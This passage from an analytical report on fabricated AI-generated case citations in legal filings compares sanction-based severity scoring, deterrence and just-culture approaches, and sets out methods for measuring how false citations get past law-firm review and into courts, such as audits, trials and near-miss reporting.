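*Green Building* and *LNU* show the role of candour especially clearly because both began with two fake citations. The comparison is imperfect because Sethi's briefs had other errors and he had cited fake cases elsewhere.

### What to record instead of the fine

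A severity score based on fines would mostly measure things other than the failure. It would rise when a lawyer lied or when the opponent's lawyers were expensive. An AI tool could look more dangerous just because its users were less honest. More than half of the entries for American lawyers in Charlotin's database would score zero.

A total of fines would also miss serious consequences. In *Buchanan v. Vuori*, a lawyer paid just $250 for AI-generated citations in a request to approve a settlement over wages. But *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (Maatman, Noelle and Underwood, 2026) reports that the judge also struck the request, which delayed the settlement, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes a Mississippi case in which the judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from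 the district for two years.

The severity index from A to I also mixes harm from the false content with harm from the court's response. *Couvrette* and *Flycatcher* both get an I because a party lost its claim or defence, but the judges ended those cases as a sanction. This problem doesn't arise with drug errors, because hospitals don't withhold treatment from a patient when a nurse gives the wrong drug. The F for *Farris* and the G for *Lacey* also came from the court's response. The scheme should therefore have a separate severity column for each kind of harm. *Couvrette* would be a D for the false content and an I for the court's response.

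With that change, a researcher could record these variables in place of the fine:

| Variable | Code for *Couvrette* |
|---|---|
| Number and type of errors | 15 fabricated citations; 8 false quotations from real sources, 3 from invented ones |
| Who caught them first | The defendants, in their own brief |
| Time from first notice to removal | 52 days (4 April to 26 May 2025) |
| What the correction disclosed | No explanation of the source |
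| New errors after notice | Six more nonexistent cases and several false quotations |
| Harm from the false content | D |
| Harm from the court's response | I |
| Penalty | $15,500 fine, $94,704 in fees and dismissal, recorded separately |

The codes are an interpretation of published accounts of the orders. The penalty is still worth recording, with the court and the date, because it is good evidence of what judges consider blameworthy.

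### The case for deterrence

Courts punish lawyers partly to make them more careful (specific deterrence) and partly to warn everyone else (general deterrence). Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough for these purposes. Farashahi quotes the *Mata* court's conclusion that $5,000 was "sufficient but not more than necessary".

Judge Manasco, who removed three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*, thought that reprimands and modest fines were "insufficient deterrents" and did not reflect the danger fake citations pose to the courts, according to Law360's *Courts 'Turning Up The Heat' On AI Fake Citation Sanctions*.

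The judge in *Couvrette* worried that a known price list might even encourage lawyers to take the risk. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", he wrote. Suppose that 5% of the citations a lawyer doesn't read are fake and that courts catch and fine one fake in ten. At $500 each, the expected fine for not reading a citation is:

0.05 × 0.1 × $500 = $2.50

For a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, reading the case for 15 minutes would cost $75. These numbers are invented and leave out the embarrassment, the angry client and the risk of suspension, but they show why a judge might want to add legal fees. Catching more of the fakes would also help, without requiring larger fines.

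However, a lawyer has to know about a risk to weigh it. Schwartz believed that ChatGPT was a search engine and could not invent cases, so a larger fine for fake cases would have meant little to him unless he had heard of such fakes. Publicity may matter more than the size of the fine. In the case where a new lawyer at a New York office had used AI, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a non-profit, Bloomberg Law reports. The court also made both co-counsel send its order and their updated AI policies to lawyers' organisations and ask them to pass the documents on to members.

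### The case for a just culture

Patient-safety specialists worry that punishment makes people hide errors. Many favour a *just culture*, in which staff can report honest errors without punishment but still face discipline for reckless conduct. In a common version, managers console someone who made a slip, coach someone who fell into a risky habit, and punish someone who knowingly ignored a serious danger.

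Under a just culture, a law firm would coach Cranford, who did not normally check citations his supervisors added, and punish Feldman, who filed more fake cases after repeated warnings. Concealment would also justify discipline, so this approach would not have protected Crabill from punishment.

The line between an honest error and a reckless one changes over time. Trusting ChatGPT in early 2023 was naive, but Elrod wrote in 2026 that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse. The same unchecked citation could therefore call for coaching in one year and punishment a few years later, although the same safeguard would have prevented it in both cases.

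Courts resemble a just culture in that they tend to go easier on lawyers who confess. In *Green Building*, the firm gave up some of its fees and promised to teach lawyers about AI, and the judge imposed no formal sanction, according to Mealey's *Attorney's Remedies Are Sufficient To Avoid AI Misuse Sanctions, Judge Says* (2025). But most of these confessions come after someone else has found the error, and safety researchers also want to hear about errors nobody else has noticed.

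Lawyers who have not been caught may have an incentive to stay silent. The Ninth Circuit wrote that there is "no upside" to denying the use of AI, which is true for lawyers who get caught. But if confessing costs $1,000 and a failed cover-up costs $10,000, a purely selfish lawyer would confess only when the chance of getting caught was above 10%. Successful cover-ups never enter the sanction record, so the record may overstate the risk of concealment.

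Courts can't simply adopt the hospital approach. A lawyer has to correct a false statement made to the court, so a confidential report to a safety team would not be enough. Opponents have also paid for hours spent searching for fake cases, so ordering the lawyer to repay them is compensation as much as punishment.

A law firm has more freedom with errors that it catches before filing. It could promise not to discipline associates who report a fake case in a draft, while still disciplining anyone who hides one. This seems like a good policy even if courts become stricter, but there is little evidence that it would reduce errors. Confidentiality probably helped the Boston hospital researchers get candid interviews, but their study did not test whether leniency made patients safer.

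### Do penalties reduce errors?

There is little direct evidence that penalties deter these failures. After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that the existing rules were enough to deter misconduct. In *Fletcher*, it wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* also reports a growing number of such filings.

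Some lawyers were clearly not deterred. In June 2025 another federal judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly, but imposed no fine and trusted that she had learned the importance of diligence and candour. She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later. Feldman submitted his last fake citation while waiting for a hearing about the earlier ones. But lawyers who were deterred by one sanction do not appear in the record a second time, so a few memorable repeat offenders are little evidence of how common repeat offending is.

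The growth of the record doesn't show whether penalties work either. If lawyers prepare three times as many filings with AI and penalties halve the share with an error, the number of bad filings still rises by 50%. The record may also have grown because more people are looking for such errors than in 2023. The lower quarterly counts in 2026 are equally weak evidence that penalties work, since better models could also explain them.

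Researchers could test whether Oregon's price list reduced fake citations by taking random samples of appeal briefs from Oregon and a similar state without a price list, from before and after December 2025, and looking up every citation. If the share of briefs with fake citations fell more in Oregon, the price list would be a plausible reason. They would have to check the briefs rather than count court decisions, since a price list might also lead opponents to report more errors. They should also ask a sample of Oregon lawyers whether they had heard of the price list.

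## Evaluating the whole chain from draft to filing

A law firm may know how often its AI tool invents cases and how well its lawyers spot planted errors without knowing how many false citations it sends to court. To estimate that number, it has to combine the two results.

### The expected number of false citations

Suppose a draft contains *n* citations and the AI tool gets a share *e* of them wrong. Someone in the office checks a share *c* of the citations and catches a share *d* of the false ones they check. The office then catches each false citation with probability c × d, so the expected number that reach the court is:

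false citations filed = n × e × (1 − c × d)

Take a brief with 30 citations and the 6.57% error rate of GPT-5.1 in the Princeton drafting experiment. The tool produces about two false citations (30 × 0.0657 ≈ 1.97). If the office checks half of the citations and catches 85% of the false ones it checks, about 1.1 remain:

1.97 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.85) ≈ 1.1

The 50% and 85% are illustrative, and a firm would have to measure its own rates by planting errors. The other rows below change one or two of the numbers. The "better tool" has the 1.23% error rate of the best GPT-4o model in the same experiment.

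| Scenario | e | c | d | False citations filed | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6.57% | 50% | 85% | 1.1 | 69% |
| Better tool | 1.23% | 50% | 85% | 0.2 | 19% |
| More checking | 6.57% | 95% | 85% | 0.4 | 32% |
| Perfect detection | 6.57% | 50% | 100% | 1.0 | 63% |
| Better tool, no checking | 1.23% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 31% |

The last column assumes that errors occur independently. If they cluster in a few briefs, fewer briefs contain an error, but the expected number of errors per brief stays the same.

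Perfect detection barely helps here because reviewers never check half of the citations. An office should therefore find out whether its reviewers open the cited cases before it trains them to read more closely.

The better tool with no checking does about as well as the worse tool with nearly everything checked. Checking still matters, because the two error rates include only nonexistent cases and mismatched names. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that a court had set aside, and *e* doesn't include these errors.

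### When checks depend on each other

Each further layer of review multiplies the result by its own (1 − c × d). If a partner also checks half of the citations and catches 85% of the false ones among them, the 1.1 falls to about 0.65. This calculation holds only if the second check doesn't depend on the first.

That assumption fails if the partner trusts the associate. Suppose the partner would normally check half of the citations, but checks only 10% after hearing that the associate has verified them. About 1.0 false citations then reach the court instead of 0.65, so the partner's review adds very little.

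The formula also assumes that people check true and false citations equally often. In *Lacey*, the associate looked up the cases he had found himself but not the ones in the AI-generated outline. If half of the citations were his and all the false ones came from the outline, he would have checked half of all the citations but none of the false ones. An evaluator should therefore measure *c* on the planted errors alone.

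Software checkers can violate the independence assumption too. Suppose one checks every citation in the 30-citation draft and catches 85% of the false ones, leaving about 0.30 false citations. A second, unrelated checker with the same detection rate would reduce that to 0.04. If the second checker has similar weaknesses and catches only 20% of what the first one missed, 0.24 remain, more than five times as many.

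A checker can repeat the original model's error. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, an article by a consultant, warns that the AI summaries in Google's search results sometimes describe a nonexistent case when given only its citation. This can happen even when the results below include a court order criticising a lawyer for citing that case. A lawyer who reads only the summary might conclude that the case is real. The article doesn't measure how often this happens, but such a search could have a good average detection rate and still miss nearly all errors of this kind.

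The best test is to run the same drafts through all the layers in their usual order. For each layer after the first, the evaluator should calculate the detection rate only on errors that got past the earlier layers.

### What a rising or falling count can mean

The chain continues after filing, all the way to the sanction record:

entries = AI-assisted filings × chance of a filed error × chance that someone notices it and a judge writes about it

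With invented numbers, there are several ways for the number of entries to double:

| What changed | AI-assisted filings | Filings with an error | Errors noticed and written about | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 2% | 5% | 100 |
| More use | 200,000 | 2% | 5% | 200 |
| Worse models or weaker review | 100,000 | 4% | 5% | 200 |
| Keener opponents and courts | 100,000 | 2% | 10% | 200 |
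| Better models, much more use | 400,000 | 1% | 5% | 200 |

In the last row, AI-assisted filings have become twice as reliable, but someone looking only at the entries would see the problem doubling.

AI use has probably grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Liu and colleagues expect the number of filings to grow too, because AI makes each one cheaper to write. This growth could cancel out the benefit of better models. But going from a 6.57% error rate to 1.23% cuts errors by a factor of 5.3, so with the same checking, AI would have to write more than five times as many citations before the total number of false ones rose.

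The decline in 2026 is just as ambiguous. Charlotin's count fell by 19% between the first quarter and the third. If AI use grew by a fifth over the same period, the product of the other two factors must have fallen by about a third (0.81 / 1.2 ≈ 0.68). The count doesn't show which of the two fell.

Decisions also lag the filings they discuss. The brief in *Fletcher* had been on file for about three months before the court questioned it. A model released in September can therefore explain little of that month's count.

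### Trials of finished work

A controlled trial can measure the combined result of drafting and checking by giving people a task and examining what they hand in. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to work with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but blind graders found only slight and uneven improvements in quality.

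In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools and also counted hallucinations in the finished work. Their 127 law students did six tasks, such as writing a legal memo and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, a general-purpose reasoning model, and two with Vincent AI, which searches a legal database (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The researchers randomised which tool each student used for each task. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on five criteria, including accuracy (AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*).

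These results come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and, for the group without AI, vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025):

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Quality gain on four of the six tasks | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved on five of the six tasks | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |

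The gains were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, with only mixed evidence that either tool improved accuracy. This could make a supervisor's job harder, because a polished memo has fewer visible signs that something is wrong with it.

vLex, which makes Vincent AI, advertised that its tool had produced "even fewer" hallucinations than humans. The difference was a single hallucination, and the researchers' own summary of *AI-Powered Lawyering* calls the two amounts roughly the same. Even the gap between o1-preview and no AI is uncertain. If a hallucination were equally likely to turn up in either group, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still occur about 12% of the time.

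If every student finished all six tasks, there were 254 pieces of work per condition. A trial would need about 600 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. The students did the work in late 2024, and both tools have changed a lot since.

The 11 hallucinations don't show whether the students checked o1-preview's answers well. They would have removed 75% of the hallucinations if it gave them 44, but only one if it gave them 12. A future trial should save everything the tool produces and count the false citations in both that output and the finished work. It could also add a second person who reviews and signs the work, since each student in this trial worked without a supervisor.

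In the comparable medical trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, the researchers knew how many errors each doctor saw because they had put the errors into ChatGPT's advice.

A second trial with law students suggests that it matters when people use AI. Four University of Minnesota professors published the trial in April 2026, and Midwest Frontier AI describes it. It involved about 100 students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the half of the trial that concerned learning, one group used AI to summarise a legal rule from five supplied sources, and the other did so without AI. Both groups then applied the rule to new facts without AI, and the group that had used it earlier did better.

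Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their second memo with Gemini. Many memos got slightly worse, and this was more likely for stronger students. The trial provides little evidence about invented cases, because the students didn't have to find any sources for the first memo.

### Random audits of filings

To find out how often false citations reach real courts, someone has to look up every citation in a random sample of filings, because experimental trials can't measure that rate.

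Suppose researchers pick 1,000 briefs at random from everything filed in one court and find a false citation in 20 of them. The true share is then plausibly between 1.2% and 3.1%. Suppose they then search the court's decisions for those 20 briefs and find that a judge wrote about one. The best estimate would be that 5% of such errors enter the record, but the true figure could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. A reliable estimate of how much the record misses would therefore require a much larger sample.

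The audit should include briefs from before 2022, because lawyers made citation errors before they had chatbots. The comparison would still not show which of the newer errors came from AI, but a large increase in citations to nonexistent cases would be hard to explain any other way.

The main objection is the time required. At 20 citations per brief and two minutes per citation, looking up the cases and quotations in 1,000 briefs would take about 670 hours. Reading each case to see whether it supports the argument would take another 5,000 hours. A sensible compromise is to look up every case and quotation but read the cases for only a random tenth of the briefs, which would take about 1,170 hours in total.

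Filings are easier to get from federal courts, which keep them in one system, PACER, but most American cases are in state courts. Hicks reports that Free Law Project will soon add filings from courts in five states to its free collection. Confidentiality is a minor problem because the filings are public, but researchers who find a fake case cited in a pending lawsuit should probably tell the court before it rules.

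### Confidential near-miss reports

An audit of filings misses every error that somebody caught in a draft. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. American pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish the pilots. South Korean pharmacists reported thousands of bad prescriptions they had caught in time.

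A law school could run a similar scheme for lawyers. The form would record what was false, what the lawyer had asked the tool to do, and who caught the error and how. It would cover only errors caught before filing.

Voluntary reports can't provide an error rate, but a firm's own log could. If its reviewers check 600 citations and reject 12 as false, they have found errors in 2%. This 2% is e × d, because it includes only the errors they caught. If practice drafts show that the reviewers catch about 85% of false citations, the tool's real error rate is about 2.4%.

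Lawyers would have good reasons to hesitate. Even without names, a report about an unusual case in a small town could identify the client. Professional privilege is a bigger problem. Opponents generally can't demand a lawyer's confidential communications with a client, or drafts the lawyer prepared for a lawsuit. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, warns that data kept by AI or cloud companies may fall outside this protection. Opponents could then subpoena it, or investigators could obtain it with a search warrant.

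A near-miss log full of prompts and drafts could create the same risk, and a client who sued the firm for negligence might ask for it too. The log should therefore contain only categories and counts, and the firm should share only totals. This would make the reports less useful for finding causes. A 2005 federal law keeps American hospitals' reports to approved patient-safety organisations out of most lawsuits. Law firms might need similar protection before they report candidly.

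### Court rules on verification

Courts are adding duties to check citations, but these duties produce less data than one might hope. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in a Florida state court represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) applies this to both lawyers and people without lawyers, and lets judges sanction anyone whose filing doesn't comply.

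The rule replaced varied local orders, several of which required people to disclose their use of AI. Local courts may no longer require that. One advantage is that nobody needs to define AI or prove where a fake case came from. But researchers lose disclosures that, however incomplete, could have helped them estimate the number of AI-assisted filings. According to Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation*, New York has proposed a similar approach, with independent verification and no routine disclosure, although a judge could still ask about AI later.

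Other states are considering their own versions. Demir describes a Texas proposal, more specific than Florida's wording, under which signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Couloumbis (2026) reports in *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* that a committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is weighing a verification rule.

The federal courts have moved more slowly. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* reports that Patty Barksdale, a magistrate judge in Florida, asked the committee that drafts federal civil rules to consider a rule like her state's. But by November 2026, the federal judiciary's work on AI rules had run into concerns about the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges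 Protest*.

A signature under the Florida rule doesn't show who opened the cited cases or when. A court could ask signers to record this in a short list and produce it only if an error came to light. Each citation would take a few seconds to record for someone already checking it, and judges would have better evidence than a lawyer's memory.

Shay Elbaum has proposed that people attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite, as Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) notes. This would help opponents who have no subscription, and most people who looked for a copy of a fake case would discover that it doesn't exist. But it wouldn't stop everyone. The lawyers in *Mata* responded to an order for copies by filing text ChatGPT had written.

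### Mandatory reporting of sanctions

In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also teaches law, proposes that Congress require the Administrative Office of the US Courts to publish national statistics on AI-related sanctions and fee awards. The office already has to report sanctions against debtors' lawyers in bankruptcy cases, and Roberts would extend this requirement by amending the law on the office's public reports. He argues that the change would not affect judges' independence because they would only report sanctions they had already imposed.

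This would improve on a database that depends partly on who sends in cases. An official count with one definition would also settle some of the differences between the totals from Charlotin, Lexis and Westlaw, at least for federal courts.

Roberts also hopes the figures would show whether larger sanctions deter lawyers, but they probably couldn't. If sanctions fell in a district with tough judges, lawyers there might have become more careful, or judges might have started to deal with fake cases informally. Only an audit of filings could separate these explanations. A count of sanctions would also leave out the many recorded cases in which the judge imposed none.

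The reports would be more useful if they covered every decision that finds a false citation, with or without a penalty. Each entry should include a link to the order, the type of error, who caught it and whether the tool was known. Roberts proposes aggregate figures, but nobody could code the individual cases from those.

Privilege and confidentiality are hardly an obstacle here, because the orders are already public. The work would also take little time. Charlotin's database had about 720 federal cases by June 2026, so at half an hour each, court staff would have spent about 360 hours on them over three years.
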